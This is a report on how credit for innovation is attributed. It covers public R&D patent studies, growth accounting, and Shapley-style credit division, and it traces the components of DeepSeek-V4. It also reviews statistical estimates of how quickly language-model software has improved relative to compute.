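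Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used differences in funding that arose by chance from the NIH's rules. Each NIH review panel considers proposals on many diseases, and a proposal's chance of funding depends on its rank within its panel. One of two equally good proposals can therefore miss out on funding because it faced stronger competition. Some areas of research received extra money by chance in this way, and companies later filed between two and three more patents for each additional $10 million. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a citation count, but it applies to proposals near the cut-off and is weak evidence of what would happen if the NIH doubled its budget or closed.

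Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, attempted something similar for the whole US economy. Their paper is the basis of "Who Really Drives Innovation?", an item that the Centre for Economic Policy Research released in April 2026. They divided over 7 million patents into three groups. Private companies and individuals funded and owned about 97%, the government funded but did not own 2%, and it both funded and owned 1%. For each quarter from 1950 to 2015 they estimated an equation of this form:

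y(t+h) − y(t−1) = α_h + β_h x(t) + γ_h w(t) + error

Here y is the logarithm of GDP or of total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The term x(t) measures the patents in one group filed in quarter t, and h is the number of quarters since then. The term w(t) covers other possible explanations for the change, including recent growth, share prices, interest rates, research spending and patents in the other groups. The coefficient β_h is the change in output that typically follows an unexpected rise in patents.

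When government-funded, privately owned patents rose by enough to increase total patents by 1%, GDP and TFP were about 0.2% higher eight or nine years later. After the same increase in privately funded patents, they were no more than 0.1% higher. Government-funded, privately owned patents make up only 2% of all patents, so they would have to grow by half to increase the total by 1%.

These baseline estimates are correlations. As a check, Gazzani and colleagues used past changes in each federal agency's research budget to isolate the patenting that came from funding decisions, and found similar results. I would be careful with this check.

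The budget changes supplied 240 variables for at most 264 quarters of data. This makes it easy to fit noise, although the team used a statistical technique that reduces this risk. Research budgets can also raise productivity through training and unpatented discoveries, and the method would count those gains as effects of patents.

The main result is that this 2% of patents explains about 20% of medium-term *fluctuations* in GDP and TFP. London Business School's *Who really drives innovation?* (2026), an article about the research, reports this as about 20% of productivity *growth*, which is a different claim. If productivity grows by an average of 2% a year and one source contributes exactly one percentage point every year, that source accounts for half of the growth but none of the fluctuations, because its contribution never varies. Conversely, a source whose contribution varies a lot can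 explain much of the fluctuation while adding little to average growth.

Gazzani and colleagues also estimate that a dollar of government-funded innovation adds about $8.90 to GDP over eight years, compared with $4.70 for a privately funded dollar. The ranges around the two figures overlap, and the figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. A publicly funded patent cost about 30 times as much as a private one ($25.1 million against $0.82 million), so it would need nearly 60 times the effect to give almost twice the return per dollar. But for the same number of extra patents, the peak effects of public and private funding differed only by a factor of about two. The estimate of return per dollar therefore deserves less confidence than the finding about fluctuations.

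Patents funded by the NIH and the National Science Foundation had the strongest links to later productivity, and those funded by the Defense Department had weaker ones. This fits TRACES better than Hindsight, but the funder is only a rough guide to the type of research. The results may also apply poorly to AI. *The public origins of American innovation*, the notes to a podcast on the paper, describes AI as the first general-purpose technology driven mainly by private capital.

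### Growth accounting and the Solow residual

TFP comes from growth accounting, a method that the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957. It starts from the growth of output and subtracts the contributions of the inputs that statisticians can measure, usually capital (machines and buildings) and labour:

residual = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and α is 0.3, then capital contributes 1.2 points and labour 0.7. The remaining 1.1 points are the Solow residual. Solow found that output per hour of work in the United States roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that the residual accounted for about seven eighths of the increase.

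The residual covers more than new technology, although many people read it as technology's contribution. Solow used the term "technical change" for anything that altered the output from given inputs, including better education. Moses Abramovitz, who had made a similar calculation a year earlier, called the residual a "measure of our ignorance". It also includes every error in measuring the inputs. In the example above, suppose that workers also became better educated, so that the effective supply of labour grew by 2% rather than 1%. Counting their education lowers the residual from 1.1 points to 0.4, although the economy itself is the same. Researchers who estimate software progress in AI by subtracting the effect of training compute face the same problem.

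The method can also give technology too little credit, because better technology encourages investment. Suppose output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 3% a year and α is one third. Growth accounting attributes one percentage point of output growth to capital and two to the residual. But in Solow's own theory of long-run growth, both output and capital per worker would eventually stop growing if technology stopped improving. Something similar may happen in AI if, as Amodei argues, more efficient methods lead companies to spend more on training.

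### Dividing credit for a joint product

Even with perfect measurements and a known formula, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose effective compute is A × T, where A is the efficiency of methods and T is training compute. If A rises from 1 to 4 and T from 1 to 10, effective compute rises from 1 to 40, a gain of 39.

Three common rules give different answers:

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to T | Question it answers |
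|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | 38% | 62% | How much of the proportional growth came from each input? |
| Removal | 77% | 92% | How much of the gain would disappear if this input had not risen? |
| Shapley | 42% | 58% | What is an even-handed division if the inputs have no natural order? |

The logarithm rule works as in the earlier example of 15-fold growth. The logarithm of 4 is 38% of the logarithm of 40, and the logarithm of 10 is the other 62%. This rule is the natural choice for comparing growth rates.

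Under the removal rule, if A had stayed at 1, the product would have reached only 10, so 30 of the 39 units of gain would be missing, or 77%. If T had stayed at 1, the product would have reached only 4, and 36 units would be missing, or 92%. The two figures add up to 169% because much of the gain needed both inputs, and the rule counts that part once for each input. An ablation, in which researchers remove one component from a system and measure how much worse it performs, measures this kind of loss. Its results are not shares of the gain and should not be added together.

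The Shapley rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings, averages each input's contribution over the possible orders in which the inputs rise. If A rises first, it adds 3 units (from 1 to 4). If it rises second, it adds 30 (from 10 to 40). The average is 16.5, or 42% of the gain. For T, the two figures are 9 and 36, which average 22.5, or 58%.

The rules disagree because they treat the joint effect of A and T differently. A alone would have added 3 units and T alone 9, and the other 27 required both. The Shapley rule splits those 27 equally, while the removal rule counts them twice. On a logarithmic scale, the joint effect disappears and all three rules give 38% and 62%, so the choice of scale matters as much as the choice of rule. This agreement depends on the formula being a simple product. If a new method saves more compute in large models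 than in small ones, the order matters even on a logarithmic scale.

The Shapley rule also helps in judging Hindsight's decision to count every event equally. If a missile is worthless when any part is missing, removal assigns 100% of the value to each part, while the Shapley rule gives the parts equal shares. Equal counting is then a defensible way to divide the credit, but it is much harder to defend when some parts only improve the missile.

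## Case tracing applied to AI: where the parts of a modern language model came from

Case tracing starts from a finished system and works backwards. DeepSeek-V4, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, is a convenient starting point because its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), names most of the parts and cites the papers behind them. The leading American companies publish much less. DeepSeek judged that its model trailed theirs in reasoning by about three to six months, so the American companies probably use many of the same parts, although outsiders can't check.

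### Eight components

The eight components below are among the best known in the history of the modern language model. Computing costs without a cited source are rough estimates based on the size of the experiment and the hardware of the time.

A network can learn only if the computer can work out how each parameter should change. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer. David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams of the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton of Carnegie Mellon University popularized it in a 1986 paper in *Nature*. They were studying a general question about learning, whether a network could form useful internal representations by itself. In one experiment, a small network learned the relationships in two family trees, which took roughly a billion operations. Others had found the method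 earlier. Seppo Linnainmaa, for instance, described the underlying algorithm in a 1970 thesis in Helsinki about rounding errors.

A mixture of experts consists of many small networks and a gate that selects which of them handle each input. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan of MIT, with Steven Nowlan and Hinton of the University of Toronto, proposed it in 1991 to stop different parts of a task from interfering with one another during learning. They tested it on telling vowels apart, which took a trivial amount of computing. In 2017 a team at Google used the idea to enlarge language and translation models without a matching increase in computing, by running only a few experts for each word. Vaswani and colleagues list the training compute of one of those translation models as 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates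 that the experiments behind DeepSeek's 2024 version used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gate selects six of 384 experts in a typical layer, and only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters are used for each token.

Attention came from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio of Jacobs University Bremen and the Université de Montréal. They wanted to fix a fault in earlier translation networks, which compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and did worse as sentences got longer. The new network kept a separate list for each source word and calculated how much weight to give each list before writing each word of the translation. With training on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. Each model trained for about five days, or something like 10¹⁸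 FLOP if it used a single GPU.

Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto published Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters, in the same year. It keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients (the directions in which the error falls or rises) and of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each step. They designed it for large, noisy optimisation problems in general and tested it on small image and text tasks, probably using less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4 trains some of its weights with AdamW, a 2017 variant from the University of Freiburg. It trains the rest with a newer method called Muon, which uses a technique the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983.

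The transformer followed in 2017. Google's researchers designed it for translation, and the larger version took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give an AI system goals that nobody could write as a formula. People compared pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and the system trained to score well on those predictions. The tests used Atari games and simulated robots, at perhaps 10¹⁶ FLOP per game. OpenAI later applied the method to text. DeepSeek-V4 uses only a modified form, in which the model itself, rather than a separate network, grades answers against written criteria, with a small set of human annotations.

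Self-attention alone does not account for word order, so a transformer needs a way to mark positions. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi, a Chinese company that builds conversational software, proposed rotary position embeddings. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position, so that a comparison between two words reflects the distance between them. Barnett estimates that the experiments used 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

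In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so developers can reward correct answers directly. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, became the best-known public demonstration of this method. The model attempted each problem several times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek's aim was to build a better reasoning model for release. It reported about 147,000 GPU-hours, which is on the order of 10²³ FLOP.

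Universities produced all four components from before 2015. Companies produced the four later ones, one of them with help from OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

### The same list under two sets of rules

Counted back from 2026, Hindsight's 20-year window would start in about 2006. TRACES had no window and sorted work by motive. The table classifies eight papers under both sets of rules. The classification is this report's illustration, not a published finding.

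| Component | Year | Hindsight's rules | TRACES's rules | Changes class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Left out as too old | Non-mission | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Left out as too old | Non-mission | Yes |
| Attention | 2014 | Technology | Mission-oriented | No |
| Adam | 2014 | Technology | Non-mission | Yes |
| Transformer | 2017 | Technology | Mission-oriented | No |
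| RLHF | 2017 | Technology | Non-mission | Yes |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | Technology | Mission-oriented | No |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2025 | Technology | Development and application | No |
| Total for pure research | | 0 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 4 |

The time window and the definitions matter equally here. Backpropagation and the mixture of experts are too old for Hindsight. Adam and RLHF are recent enough, but each is a method and so would count as technology under Hindsight. Neither was developed for a particular application, so both are non-mission on a strict reading of TRACES. A reader who counts general-purpose methods as mission-oriented would find two non-mission cases out of eight instead of four. Treating only RLHF as mission-oriented, as Hindsight treated the transistor, would leave three, since OpenAI and DeepMind were both trying to build working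 AI systems.

The results also depend on which paper is chosen as the source. A Hindsight team would probably have traced the mixture of experts to Google's 2017 work and never recorded the 1991 paper. Using the 2017 paper instead of the 1991 one would lower the TRACES count to three.

The table does not apply Hindsight's rule that a trace should ignore whatever a system shares with its predecessor. DeepSeek's earlier models already used all eight components or versions of them, so the rule, applied strictly, would exclude them. The trace would instead cover Muon, new ways of compressing attention, modified connections between layers, and a technique for merging several specialist models into one. For these, *DeepSeek-V4* mostly cites papers from 2024 to 2026. Tracing only the latest improvements would therefore suggest that AI progress depends on very recent work, mainly in companies, while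 tracing the whole model leads back to universities in the 1980s and 1990s.

Starting from a different model would also change the list. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that is likewise a mixture of experts. But Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it has no rotary position embeddings. Because the list has only eight items, replacing one can change the result by more than ten percentage points.

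Scale and most of the engineering are missing from both counts. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule (49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens), nearly 100 times as much as the most compute-intensive item on the list. Training was also unstable, with sudden jumps in the error. DeepSeek's engineers found two remedies: limiting certain values inside the network to a fixed range and, when the error jumped, having the gate choose experts with slightly outdated parameters. They say they do not fully understand why either works. Without such fixes, the eight famous components might not have produced a usable model of this size.

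### The National Academies' diagrams

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, produced a version of TRACES for computing in 1995, a diagram linking government-funded research to the industries that grew out of it. It became known as the "tire tracks" diagram and has since been updated (Gianchandani, 2012). The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) shows university research as red tracks, company research as blue tracks and products as green lines. Arrows between the tracks show people, ideas and software moving in every direction, including from companies back to universities. The Computing Community Consortium (2025), which promotes computing research, counts more than 800 data points in the diagram and says its tracks lead to companies with over a trillion dollars in annual revenue.

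The diagrams are good evidence against the assumption that the industry developed on its own, which the National Academies wanted to correct. They also show long delays. Neural networks disappointed for decades before they revived, and the 2020 report credits the revival to the combination of new algorithms, new sources of data and much more computing power.

But a committee chose the examples after it knew which research had succeeded. The National Academies call the diagram "of necessity incomplete" and say that versions before 2012 did not preserve documentation for their links. The diagram has no tracks for research that led nowhere, so it cannot show what share of research succeeds. That weakens the report's advice that governments should keep funding a field through its bad years, since a fair test of that advice would include fields that never recovered. The revenue figures don't measure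 the value of the research either. The report traces Google's success to at least five areas of research, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed, or how much was due to the company's own engineering and investment.

### Barnett's catalogue

To find out whether limits on computing power would slow the search for better methods, Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers had used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier versions they built on. Barnett took them from the models' technical reports instead of choosing famous cases. The innovations range from new network designs to ways of spreading a training run over many chips.

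For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper and estimated the total compute of all the models trained for it, including the ablations, and the capacity of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The estimates are rough. The total for the transformer paper is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but Vaswani and colleagues trained two large translation models that alone would have taken 4.6 × 10¹⁹ by their own figure. An error of this size matters little because the catalogue runs from 10¹⁸ to almost 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

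Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any compute. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check the results without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method of dividing a model among chips on machines with a capacity of about 480,000 TFLOP/s, equivalent to several hundred of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

Among the other 27, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. The price of computing fell by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation almost doubled annually. Training compute for the largest models grew faster, at about 5-fold a year. If both rates are right, the experiments behind published innovations shrank by about half each year relative to the largest training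 runs.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and adds that these figures may even overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. On current trends, however, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap near those levels might then slow progress.

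The two caps together would block more innovations than either would alone. Only about 13 of the 36 innovations in the table satisfy both, because the methods that use little compute often need many chips. The table has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, and 12 of them exceed the GPT-2 limit. Those 12 probably needed large machines too, so the eight-chip cap could have blocked more than half of the full list.

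Several other gaps in the catalogue make innovation appear to take less compute than it does. The catalogue includes only experiments reported in successful papers, so it omits abandoned ideas and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models. It leaves out the earlier research on which each paper built. It also excludes post-training and whatever closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret, which may have taken much more compute.

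The catalogue doesn't go as far back as Hindsight did. Its oldest entry dates from 2014, and backpropagation, the first attention paper and the original Adam are all missing, perhaps because technical reports mostly cite what readers might not already know. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations. Academics produced three of the four from before 2018, but only four of the 32 since then. These counts may exaggerate the shift from academia to companies, because developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself.

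Crediting each innovation to whoever had the idea first would also change the results. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) did this by tracing each innovation to the earliest paper found in the chain of citations. Barnett credits multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, to a paper from April 2024, while *DeepSeek-V4* cites work on it from 2020. Earlier papers usually date from when computers were less powerful, so tracing innovations further back would tend to lower the estimates of how much computing power they required.

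A more serious problem is that every innovation counts equally, as in Hindsight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the transformer and the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how to balance a model's size against its training data. The transformer would have fitted easily under the GPT-2 cap, but the experiments behind the scaling law took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 50 times the cap. The cap's effect would therefore have depended more on whether much smaller experiments could have revealed the same law than on the other 34 innovations.

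## Statistical studies of published models

Barnett's catalogue lists innovations without measuring how much each one improved a model. Statistical studies compare whole models instead of individual innovations. If a 2023 model performs better than its training compute would have allowed in 2015, they count the difference as software progress.

### Software progress as a residual

Ideally, researchers would train an old design with a modern amount of compute and measure how well it performed. In some fields, this kind of test is easy. Ho and colleagues describe one with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better methods had helped roughly as much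 as two decades of better hardware. The same test on language models would require spending millions of dollars to train an obsolete design.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured progress in image recognition by training newer designs until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This is a direct measurement, but it applies only to AlexNet's level of accuracy, which was no longer impressive by 2019.

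A later statistical study of the same task, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months. At that rate, it would fall about 650-fold over seven years, instead of 44-fold. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they attributed about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models in their 2024 paper, which became the standard reference. They proceeded as follows:

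1. They collected test results for more than 400 language models on three standard bodies of text. For about 230 of these they also knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the publication date. They used at most three models from any one paper.
2. They extended the scaling law so that the error also falls with the date of publication.
3. They fitted about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each one predicted models left out of the fit.
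4. They converted the effect of the date into the amount of compute that would have had the same effect.

The extended formula is:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−ut) + (B/D^β) × e^(−vt)

L is again the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while t is the time in years since a reference date. The constant u is the yearly rate at which the first term shrinks when N stays the same, and v is the corresponding rate for the second term when D stays the same. Ho and colleagues left out E, the error that no model can remove, because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

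The ratio v/β is the yearly growth rate of "effective data". If v and β were both 0.04, the ratio would be 1, and a year of progress would help as much as multiplying the dataset by e, or about 2.7. The ratio u/α is the yearly growth rate of effective parameters. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the sum of the two ratios is the growth rate of effective compute from software.

Like Solow's residual, the estimate includes everything that changed over the years except the measured inputs, here N and D, so the procedure does not identify any new method.

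Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so it fell roughly threefold each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months.

Ho and colleagues' best-known figure is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Their dataset starts in 2012, but the figure starts in 2014 because that is the date of the earliest model with known training compute. They calculated it by extending the average rate, a doubling every 7.5 months, over nine years. They did not observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Their preferred version of the formula gives a doubling every 6.1 months, which would produce a gain of more than 200,000-fold over nine years.

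The division of credit between compute and software is less sensitive than the total. On a logarithmic scale, 22,000-fold is 4.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training compute grew by about 17 million-fold in the paper's chart, or 7.2 orders, and by "around one-million-fold" in its text, or 6 orders. Compute therefore gets 62% of the credit using the chart's figure or 58% using the text's, and software gets about 40%. The preferred formula's faster rate would lower compute's share only to between 53% and 58%. Over the full confidence interval, however, compute's share could be from 31% to 83% using the chart's figure.

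Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley rule to divide credit for the fall in prediction error itself, and attributed 60% to 95% of it to compute. The software share declined over time. It was about 44% for the step from a 2012 recurrent network to an improved one from 2016, but only 5% for the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 a year later. They thought the share had most likely declined because spending on compute had accelerated, since they found no sign that software progress had slowed.

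They estimated that the transformer alone improved models as much as using 9.6 times the compute would have (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which is 23% of all software gains on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown had found that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than an earlier design on one translation test. The transformer's estimated share would be larger if its advantage grew with compute, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest.

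The preferred formula explained about 91% of the variation among models that were not used to fit it, but it could still be wrong about how much progress came from better methods and how much from more compute. Later models usually had both, so formulas that credit them very differently can predict almost equally well.

### When budgets and methods go together

Under the formula, every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and can bias the result. If the laboratories with the most money also have the best methods, their large models do well because of both their size and those methods, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to size. It then overestimates the value of scale, attributes too little improvement to the date, and so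 underestimates software progress.

The bias could also go the other way. A company with better methods may be able to lead the field with a smaller training run and have no reason to pay for a larger one. Small models would then do surprisingly well, and the regression would understate the value of scale and overstate software progress. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the direction of the bias depends only on whether better methods tend to be used with larger or smaller datasets.

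The bias can be large. Whitfill simulated laboratories whose methods improved by 45% a year, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. The standard procedure estimated the improvement at only 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

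Some evidence suggests that the estimate of β is too low. In controlled experiments, where every model uses the same methods, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is v/β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting for this would shrink a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year, and the 22,000-fold gain over nine years to about threefold. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

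The factor of nine is probably too pessimistic, and Whitfill presents it only as a first pass. Much of the gap in β could come from leaving out E. Suppose a model's error is 2.0, of which 1.8 can never be removed and the rest comes from having too little data. With a true β of 0.37, doubling the data cuts the removable 0.2 by 23%, but the total by only about 2%. Fitting a formula without E would then give a β of about 0.03. Leaving out E would shrink v in much the same way, so the ratio v/β could still be roughly right. Ho and colleagues checked versions with E and found that the doubling time barely changed.

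The results may still be biased, because nobody assigned compute to laboratories at random. Whitfill suggests running controlled experiments or looking for events that changed a laboratory's compute without changing its methods. Azoulay and colleagues took the second approach when they used chance differences in NIH funding.

### Estimates since 2024

The three bodies of text that Ho and colleagues used measure little of a model's ability in programming or mathematics, and most newer tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 38 tests and 179 models on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they were never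 given the same test.

Next they related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share methods and data but differ in size, which largely avoids Whitfill's problem. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so better software had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

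The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4-fold a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. The calculation also leaves out distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, and it assumes that software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

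*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used a simpler method. For each of several scores on a combined index of ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute required fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An average weighted toward the better-documented scores was almost 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

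Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar level with far less about a week later, too soon for the field to have made years of progress. In the comments on the post, a critic argued that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the results. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that particular claim.

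Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is attainable and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher included distilled models because followers will use them. This is reasonable for predicting how capabilities spread, but it makes the 16-fold figure a poor measure of how much improved methods advance the best models.

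In 2026 Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI and put software progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. This figure is a judgement and includes post-training, for which there is little public data. The review also lists an estimate of 3-fold a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

The last column of the table shows how much of the growth in effective compute would come from compute itself, on a logarithmic scale, if training compute grew 5-fold a year.

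| Estimate | Main coverage | Gain per year | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (90%) | 59% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (three model families) | 47% |
| Scher, 2025, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) | 37% |
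| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 41% |

The central estimates differ on whether compute or software contributed more. The 2026 range of 2 to 50 is compatible with a compute share of anywhere from 29% to 70%.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three figures that agree much better: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a guess by Amodei of about 4-fold a year, and an estimate of 3-fold by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. But the first is about pretraining compute, the second is an executive's impression, and the third comes from the falling price of *running* models, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right about training.

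At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found this hard to explain by changes in design alone, and suspected that much of it came from better data and from methods whose efficiency gains grow with scale.

### The "secret sauce" study

All these estimates treat software as something the whole field shares. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also asked how much belongs to particular companies. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open models and modified versions of them. For each one they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They fitted this regression:

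ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ c + δ_t + ν_j + ε

The left-hand side is the model's score y, corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute. The term δ_t is the average advantage of models from period t, which measures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν_j is the average advantage of developer j, the "secret sauce". The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

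The regression estimates how much better a model scored than its compute predicts, and how much of that advantage it shared with other models of its time and with other models from its developer. Because the regression compares models from the same developer, a company's consistently better methods no longer inflate the estimated effect of compute. This removes part of the bias that Whitfill described, but not the part that arises if a company saves its largest runs for its best methods.

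A tenfold increase in compute raised a model's score by 0.79 in log-odds, enough to lift 50% to about 69%. At the same compute, models from the last of the three periods (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Shared progress therefore had the same effect as about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was between three- and fourfold a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate, although the test and the models are different.

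The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to a group of small developers. The estimates are about 61 times for Nvidia and Microsoft, 10 times for OpenAI, 9 times for Anthropic and 2.3 times for DeepSeek. The OpenAI and Anthropic estimates rest on few models, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. The study's evidence for secret sauce therefore comes mainly from companies that publish small models, rather than from OpenAI and Anthropic, which people most often suspect of having it.

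Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. After accounting for the period and the developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The gap may reflect experiments that went well or badly, or models built for purposes other than general knowledge. It also includes the errors in the compute estimates.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in log-odds, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Compute mattered far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the best of the last period. They summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80% to 90%.

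Those percentages are shares of a model's *level* of performance, and they depend on the starting point because log-odds have no natural zero. Differences between two models are easier to interpret. The table shows the study's breakdown of the differences between the best models of each period, and between the first and the smallest models from major developers to pass a score of 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
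|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30% to 85%, while estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold. The added compute alone would predict a larger improvement, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, date and developer would predict. The training compute used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with better techniques compensating for the reduction. If small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

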